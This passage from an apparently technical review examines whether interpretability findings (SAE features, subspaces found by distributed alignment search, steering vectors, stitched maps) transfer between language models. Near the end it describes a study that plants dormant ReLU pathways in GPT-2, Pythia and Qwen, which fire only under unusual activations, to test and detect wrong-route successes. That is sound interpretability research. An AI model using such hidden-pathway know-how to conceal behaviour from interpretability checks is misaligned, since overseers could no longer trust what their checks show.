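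A model does not necessarily use the information that can be read from it in the same way. The tests of promoted tokens and steering are therefore more informative about causal transfer than the correlations, because training never optimized the features' effects on the output. The results of these tests were clearly positive, but more modest than the correlations.

Training a joint dictionary also starts from a random seed. Ognev and colleagues report that three runs of SharedSAE explain the same amount of variance to within 0.003, but the studies of single models show that two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well and still contain different features. Retraining SharedSAE might therefore produce a different set of features on which all four models agree.

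### Why the recurrence rates are not comparable

It is tempting to conclude from these figures that features are far more universal than neurons, since 30 or 75 per cent of features recur and only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons do. The percentages answer different questions:

| | Neurons in GPT-2 | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a new seed | The whole model | The SAE only | The SAE only |
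| Activations compared or reconstructed | MLP hidden layer | MLP output | Residual stream |
| Measure | Correlation of activations, minus a baseline | Cosine of encoder and of decoder directions | Cosine of decoder directions |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.7 for both | 0.7 |
| Result | 1 to 5% | 30% (Llama 3 8B), 42% (Pythia-160M) | 75% on average |

The most important difference is in the first row. Finding a model's neurons requires no training, so 100 per cent of them recur if the model stays the same. This is the right comparison for the 30 and 75 per cent for features, and it shows that features are less reproducible than neurons by this standard. The right comparison for the 1 to 5 per cent for neurons is the share of features that recur when the model itself has a new seed, which neither study of SAE seeds measured.

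The thresholds are also on different scales. A cosine compares weights and a correlation compares activity on a particular text, and there is no general way to convert one into the other. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, where the best of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. Dictionary size is another problem, because the researcher chooses it. Doubling a dictionary can lower the share of features that recur even though the model is unchanged, whereas a layer of GPT-2 medium always has 4,096 neurons.

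Even the 75 per cent and 30 per cent figures are hard to compare. Both come from comparing pairs of dictionaries, since the average reappearance rate is the share of features that have a match in one other SAE. But Paulo and Belrose require agreement in the encoder as well as the decoder, and their Llama dictionary is eight times as large. The gap between the figures may reflect these choices as much as any difference between Llama and GPT-2.

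Ognev and colleagues come closest to a common scale. They measured how well each unit's activations correlate with those of its best partner, or of the same feature in SharedSAE, and took the median:

| Units compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Residual coordinates of different models | 0.14 |
| Features of separate SAEs on different models | 0.45 |
| Features of two SAEs on the same model | 0.77 |
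| The same SharedSAE feature in different models | 0.79 |

Features of separate SAEs match much better across models than residual coordinates do. The match falls from 0.77 between two SAEs trained on the same model to 0.45 between SAEs trained on different models, which suggests that most of the mismatch comes from the models rather than the SAEs' seeds. However, the 0.77 comes from a single pair of SAEs for Qwen. This comparison does not include neurons, and the models differ in design and training text as well as seed.

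The five public copies of GPT-2 small would allow a direct comparison of features and neurons. One could train several SAEs on each copy, keep the features that recur in most of that copy's SAEs, and match them to features in the other copies by excess correlation, using the same text and cut-off of 0.5 as for neurons. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same copy would show the highest agreement the method allows. Ablating the matched features and the matched neurons on the same prompts would then show which kind of unit better predicts an effect in another copy.

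## Subspaces and fitted maps between models

Two networks can represent the same things in matching subspaces even when none of their individual axes match, so some researchers compare whole subspaces instead of single directions. Early comparisons of vision networks found shared subspaces even where few single units matched. In GPT-2, the unstable SAE features spanned much the same subspace from one dictionary to the next.

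### The same plane with different axes

Suppose two models keep track of two quantities, x and y, and the output score m equals x in both. Model A stores x in one coordinate and y in another, while model B stores the same pair after a 45-degree rotation:

h_A = (x, y)

h_B = ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2)

If x and y are uncorrelated and vary equally widely, A's first coordinate correlates at 0.71 with each of B's coordinates. It has two equally good counterparts, and neither is right. (In 768 dimensions, a random rotation would lower the best correlation to about 0.1.) Interventions on B's single coordinates also have the wrong effects:

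| Intervention | Drop in m when x = 3, y = 1 | Drop in m when x = 3, y = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero A's first coordinate | 3 | 3 |
| Zero B's first coordinate | 1 | 2 |
| Zero B's second coordinate | 2 | 1 |
| Zero the whole plane in either model | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the direction (0.71, 0.71) from B | 3 | 3 |

The two prompts differ only in y, which affects neither model's output. But zeroing one of B's coordinates removes a mixture of x and y, so its effect changes with y and can't be predicted from A's constant effect of 3. Zeroing the whole plane works the same way in both models, and a researcher can do it without knowing the angle between the axes. The intervention in the last row removes x and keeps y, which requires knowing that angle.

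The same pattern can occur within one network. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained small one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, where results wrap around (112 + 2 = 1), in two artificial languages with no shared tokens. For each language, they averaged the final residual vector over all problems with the same answer. They defined the answer subspace as the span of the eight directions along which these 113 averages vary most. Within a model, the two languages' subspaces nearly coincided, with an average cosine of 0.944, where 1 means identical. But the vectors for the same number in the two languages were unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.015.

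A model trained only on addition can get every sum right with a different arrangement of numbers for each language, because doubling every number in a correct sum, such as 2 + 3 = 5, gives another correct sum, 4 + 6 = 10. Doubling doesn't always preserve which number is larger, however, once results wrap around. When Riemenschneider and Frank also trained models to pick the larger of two numbers, the average cosine rose to 0.843. In the addition-only models, ablating nearly the same subspace would remove the answer in either language, but the patch that changes an answer from 5 to 7 in one language would not do so in the other.

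### Distributed alignment search

In the two-dimensional example we know the angle. In a real model, researchers can use distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the relevant directions by gradient descent. Let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, h the activation vector on one prompt, and h_s the vector on a source prompt. DAS replaces h with

h + RRᵀ(h_s − h)

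This amounts to rotating h so that the chosen directions become the first k axes, replacing the values on those axes with the source's, and rotating back. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only R to make the swap produce the answer that goes with the source's value.

Suppose model B has x = 3 and y = 1 on the first prompt, and x = 5 and y = 2 on the source. Its vectors are (1.41, 2.83) and (2.12, 4.95). If DAS finds the direction (0.71, 0.71), the swap raises the value along it from 3 to 5 and gives (2.83, 4.24), the vector for x = 5 with y still at 1. Swapping either of B's coordinates instead would change both x and y.

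Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, applied DAS to texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They looked for a subspace that controls which colour Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, gives for the cup. Near the end of the network, they replaced the part of the activation inside the subspace with its value from another text. A learned subspace of rank 1 (a single direction) switched the model to the painting's colour in 96% of held-out cases on average, compared with 56% for a random direction and 59% for the difference between average activations. A swap along almost any direction carries over some of the colour from the other text, so the evidence for a special direction is the margin of 40 percentage points over a random one.

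This result comes from one model. The average covers three seeds of the experiment, all run on the same Qwen2.5-3B weights. Steele and colleagues obtained similar results in Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, but they learned a new subspace in each, so the finding was replicated, as with Yavuz's neurons, rather than transferred between models.

They did test transfer between kinds of text. For example, a subspace they trained on hypothetical statements also controlled the colours in statements about beliefs or the past. They scored transfer on a scale where 0 is the success of a random subspace and 1 is the subspace's success on the kind of text it was trained on. The average was 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3.

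### Subspaces taken from another model

The most direct test of a shared subspace is to find it in one network and ablate the same directions in another. Riemenschneider and Frank did this as a control, with 20 models from different starting weights in each training condition. They replaced the part of the final residual vector inside an eight-dimensional subspace with its average, and measured how far accuracy on held-out additions fell, where 1 would be a fall from perfect to zero:

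| Source of the subspace | Models trained on addition | Models trained on addition and maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same language | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| Same model, other language | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| Another model, same language | 0.001 | 0.229 |
| Random directions | 0.001 | 0.234 |

In the addition-only models, removing the subspace from another model did as little damage as removing a random one. Removing almost any eight of the 128 dimensions hurt models that also learned the maximum, but again removing the other model's subspace was no worse than removing a random one. The average cosine between the answer subspaces of separately trained addition-only models was 0.216, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces.

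The models may have learned the same things despite this failure. Riemenschneider and Frank fitted no map between them. If the models' residual streams differ by something like a random rotation, as McCann found for Pythia, the eight directions that carry the answer in one model are arbitrary directions in the next. The control rules out transferring a residual subspace by its coordinates. A researcher needs a map between the two streams, and the experiment doesn't show whether a map would be enough.

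### Linear maps and stitching

To fit a map, a researcher runs both models on the same texts and looks for a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

with the smallest squared error, usually with a penalty on large entries of M (ridge regression). M doesn't have to be square, so the models can differ in width. Stitching is one way to test such a map. Model A computes its first layers, the map converts the resulting vector, and model B's remaining layers finish the prediction.

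Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They trained the two maps together and penalized them for failing to undo each other. The losses on web text were:

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller first, larger last | Larger first, smaller last |
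|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The first half of GPT-2 small, stitched to the second half of GPT-2 medium, predicts almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone. The larger model's later layers can evidently use the converted vectors, but their extra capacity doesn't improve the predictions. The stitched Pythia and Gemma models do worse than either of the models they were made from. Two copies of a model that differ only in their seed should be easier to stitch than any of these pairs because they have the same width and depth.

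A low loss after stitching still doesn't show that an intervention carries over. For that, researchers convert a single direction. The usual test case is a steering vector, a direction that they add to the residual stream to push the output towards a concept. It is often the difference between two average activations, so the offset cancels and the vector v becomes Mv in the second model. (*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which converts steering vectors from small models for larger ones of the same family, keeps the offset.)

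The title of *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer et al., 2025) makes the most direct claim of transfer between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) group it with studies that use learned maps to carry steering vectors across model sizes and families, and that evaluate the vectors by the behaviour they produce in the receiving model.

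Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language of Gemma 2 2B's answers and converted them for use in Gemma 2 9B. For some languages the converted vector worked about as well as one computed in the larger model, and for others it hardly worked at all, with few cases in between.

Sadeghi and Becker compared steering with detection across three model families, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, without examples of the concepts they later tested, truthfulness and positive sentiment. For steering, they scaled each push so that it changed the predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount. For detection, they used probes, which are directions w whose dot product with a model's vector h indicates whether a concept is present. Moving a probe from model A to model B requires a map in the opposite direction, from B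 to A. If M′ converts B's vectors into A's frame, then w · (M′h_B) = (M′ᵀw) · h_B, so the probe to use in B is M′ᵀw.

The six ordered pairs of models and two concepts give twelve cases. Converted probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Converted steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker describe this gap as a tendency because nine of the cases were inconclusive by criteria they had fixed in advance. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on texts about the concepts. Still, Ognev and colleagues saw a similar gap in SharedSAE, where descriptions of what activates a feature carried over better than the feature's effects.

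### When a rotation is enough

An unrestricted linear map can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested how much of this freedom is necessary. For each of several thousand words, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the word's logit on average over many texts. This direction is essentially the gradient g from the first-order formula, averaged over contexts, with the word's logit as the score.

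Researchers fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to convert the directions of 300 other words. They then added each converted direction to the receiving model's residual stream and recorded the changes in 2,499 other words. For instance, pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late layers with the changes produced by the receiving model's own direction. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were 92 per cent as high. When the researchers shuffled the word pairings, the correlation disappeared.

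The rotation also works between a text-only model and one that processes images. Murphy and Brostow used it to convert the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's vectors for "elephant" and "dog", then added the result to one half of a picture of two dogs. Qwen3-VL-2B's answer then included an elephant in that half only. In similar tests with several models and objects, the converted vectors changed the answer for the chosen half in 92 per cent of cases.

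Normalization may explain part of this. A model without it could have its residual stream expressed in any stretched or skewed coordinates and still compute the same function. Murphy and Brostow show that with RMSNorm, only rotations combined with uniform scaling preserve the function, so the angles between directions are fixed within each model. Two models could still have different angles, however. Replacing the normalization in an image model did not make the rotation perform any worse relative to an unrestricted map, so normalization can't be the whole cause. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that different models learn the same relations between concepts because they learn about the same world.

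### What a fitted map can create by itself

Pairing a neuron with one in a second model only selects an axis that the second model already has. In GPT-2 small, this is a choice among 36,864 neurons, equivalent to about 15 yes-or-no decisions. A linear map between two 768-dimensional residual streams has 589,824 free parameters (768 × 768), not counting the offset, and a rotation has 294,528. With this much freedom, the fitting procedure may create the agreement it is supposed to measure.

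When fitted on 768 activation vectors or fewer, the map can usually match any targets perfectly, even random numbers. With 7,680 vectors of pure noise in each model, it would still explain about 10 per cent of the variance on those vectors and none on new ones. Testing on new text reveals this kind of error, but the test should also include tasks or concepts left out of the fitting, as Sadeghi and Becker did with truthfulness and Murphy and Brostow did with their 300 words.

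Swapping random subspaces of the same rank gives a baseline for an arbitrary swap, such as 0.56 in Qwen2.5-3B. For a fitted map, a better control is a map fitted to shuffled pairs, because it has as many free parameters as the real one.

Comparing untrained models shows how much agreement comes from shared inputs or a shared vocabulary. Murphy and Brostow gave the layers of ten language models random weights but kept each model's trained unembedding. They then compared the angles between word directions across models, using a measure that is 0 for unrelated sets of angles and 1 for matching ones. The models with random layers scored 0.57, and the trained models scored 0.78. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the unembedding vectors, and the learned layers add about 0.21.

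Even a map that passes all of these tests can misrepresent causes. Suppose model A has two coordinates that both equal x on every text, but later layers use only the first. Model B stores x once and uses it. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it predicts B's x as half the first coordinate plus half the second. This prediction is almost exact on any new text. But adding 2 to A's second coordinate changes nothing in A's output, while the map converts that change into an increase of 1 in B's x. Adding 2 to the first coordinate changes A's output by 2 and B's by 1.

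To rule this out, researchers must intervene in both models and compare the effects. The steering studies mostly test whether a converted vector works in the receiving model, often in comparison with that model's own vector. Murphy and Brostow do report how far two models agree when each receives its own direction for the same word. The rank correlation between their side effects was 0.44 to 0.45, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for converted directions. The effects measured in one model were thus a weaker guide to the other than the converted direction was. These correlations are based on each word's average change over prompts, so they don't test prediction on individual prompts.

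A map could also help check matched neurons. One could fit a rotation Q between two copies of GPT-2 small on ordinary text, separately match neurons by correlating their activations, and then test whether a neuron's rotated output weights Qw_i point in the same direction as its counterpart's weights w_j. Since neither procedure uses the other's result, agreement would be fairly strong evidence that the two neurons write the same thing.

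### Right answers by the wrong route

A subspace swap can produce the right answer through a route that the model does not use on ordinary text. To measure how easily this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP block, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly above the highest value that u · x reaches on any test prompt. If that value is 3, b might be 3.2. The unit is then silent on every prompt, and the model behaves as before. But if a swap pushes u · x to 4.2, the unit activates and pushes the output towards one answer.

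Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off and repeat each swap. Suppose a swap should change the model's answer from "he" to "she". If "she" leads by 2.0 with the pathways on but trails by 0.5 with them off, the swap gave the expected answer only because of the planted pathways.

On a task of this sort, they trained DAS on the altered models. In every model, for three of the four kinds of pathway, the planted units supplied more than half of the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes. The shortcut was easier for gradient descent to use than the model's own mechanism. On subject-verb agreement, the share of such successes was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. In the fourth kind of pathway, every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual. DAS relied on this kind much less, in 6 to 25 per cent of its successes on the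 pronoun task.

On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far swapped activations are from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting these cases in all four models, because the swapped activations tended to be closer to natural ones when success came through the planted route than when it was genuine. A penalty on unusual activity in later layers worked better. In GPT-2, it reduced the share of successes that relied on the first three kinds of pathway from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while DAS still succeeded in 87 to 89 per cent of cases.

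Defenders of subspace methods can reply that these pathways are artificial. Researchers had already disputed how often such routes occur in ordinary models, and Liu and Chen found little sign of them there. They kept later neurons within their ranges on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. For standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. The exception, in Qwen2.5-7B, was a form of DAS barred from using the main direction for the task. On subject-verb agreement, 49 of its 154 successes looked suspicious when they also excluded the largest component of the activations. In the altered models, however, the check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-route successes for the first three kinds of pathway but at most 2.6 per cent for the fourth.

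A related objection is that an arbitrarily flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. Steele and colleagues answer that their method allows only a few perpendicular directions, that they count only the margin over random subspaces, and that they would not expect a mere fit to work on other kinds of text. This defence is reasonable for a rank-1 subspace, which has 767 free parameters in a 768-entry stream, but weaker for a full linear map between two models.

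Liu and Chen acknowledge that control through unusual activity may be acceptable to someone who claims only that a subspace is sufficient to control a model's behaviour. It is a problem for causal transfer, because training does little to shape pathways that ordinary text never activates, so there is no reason to expect networks trained from different seeds to share them. A swap that succeeds through such a pathway in one network may fail in the other even if the map between the networks is accurate.
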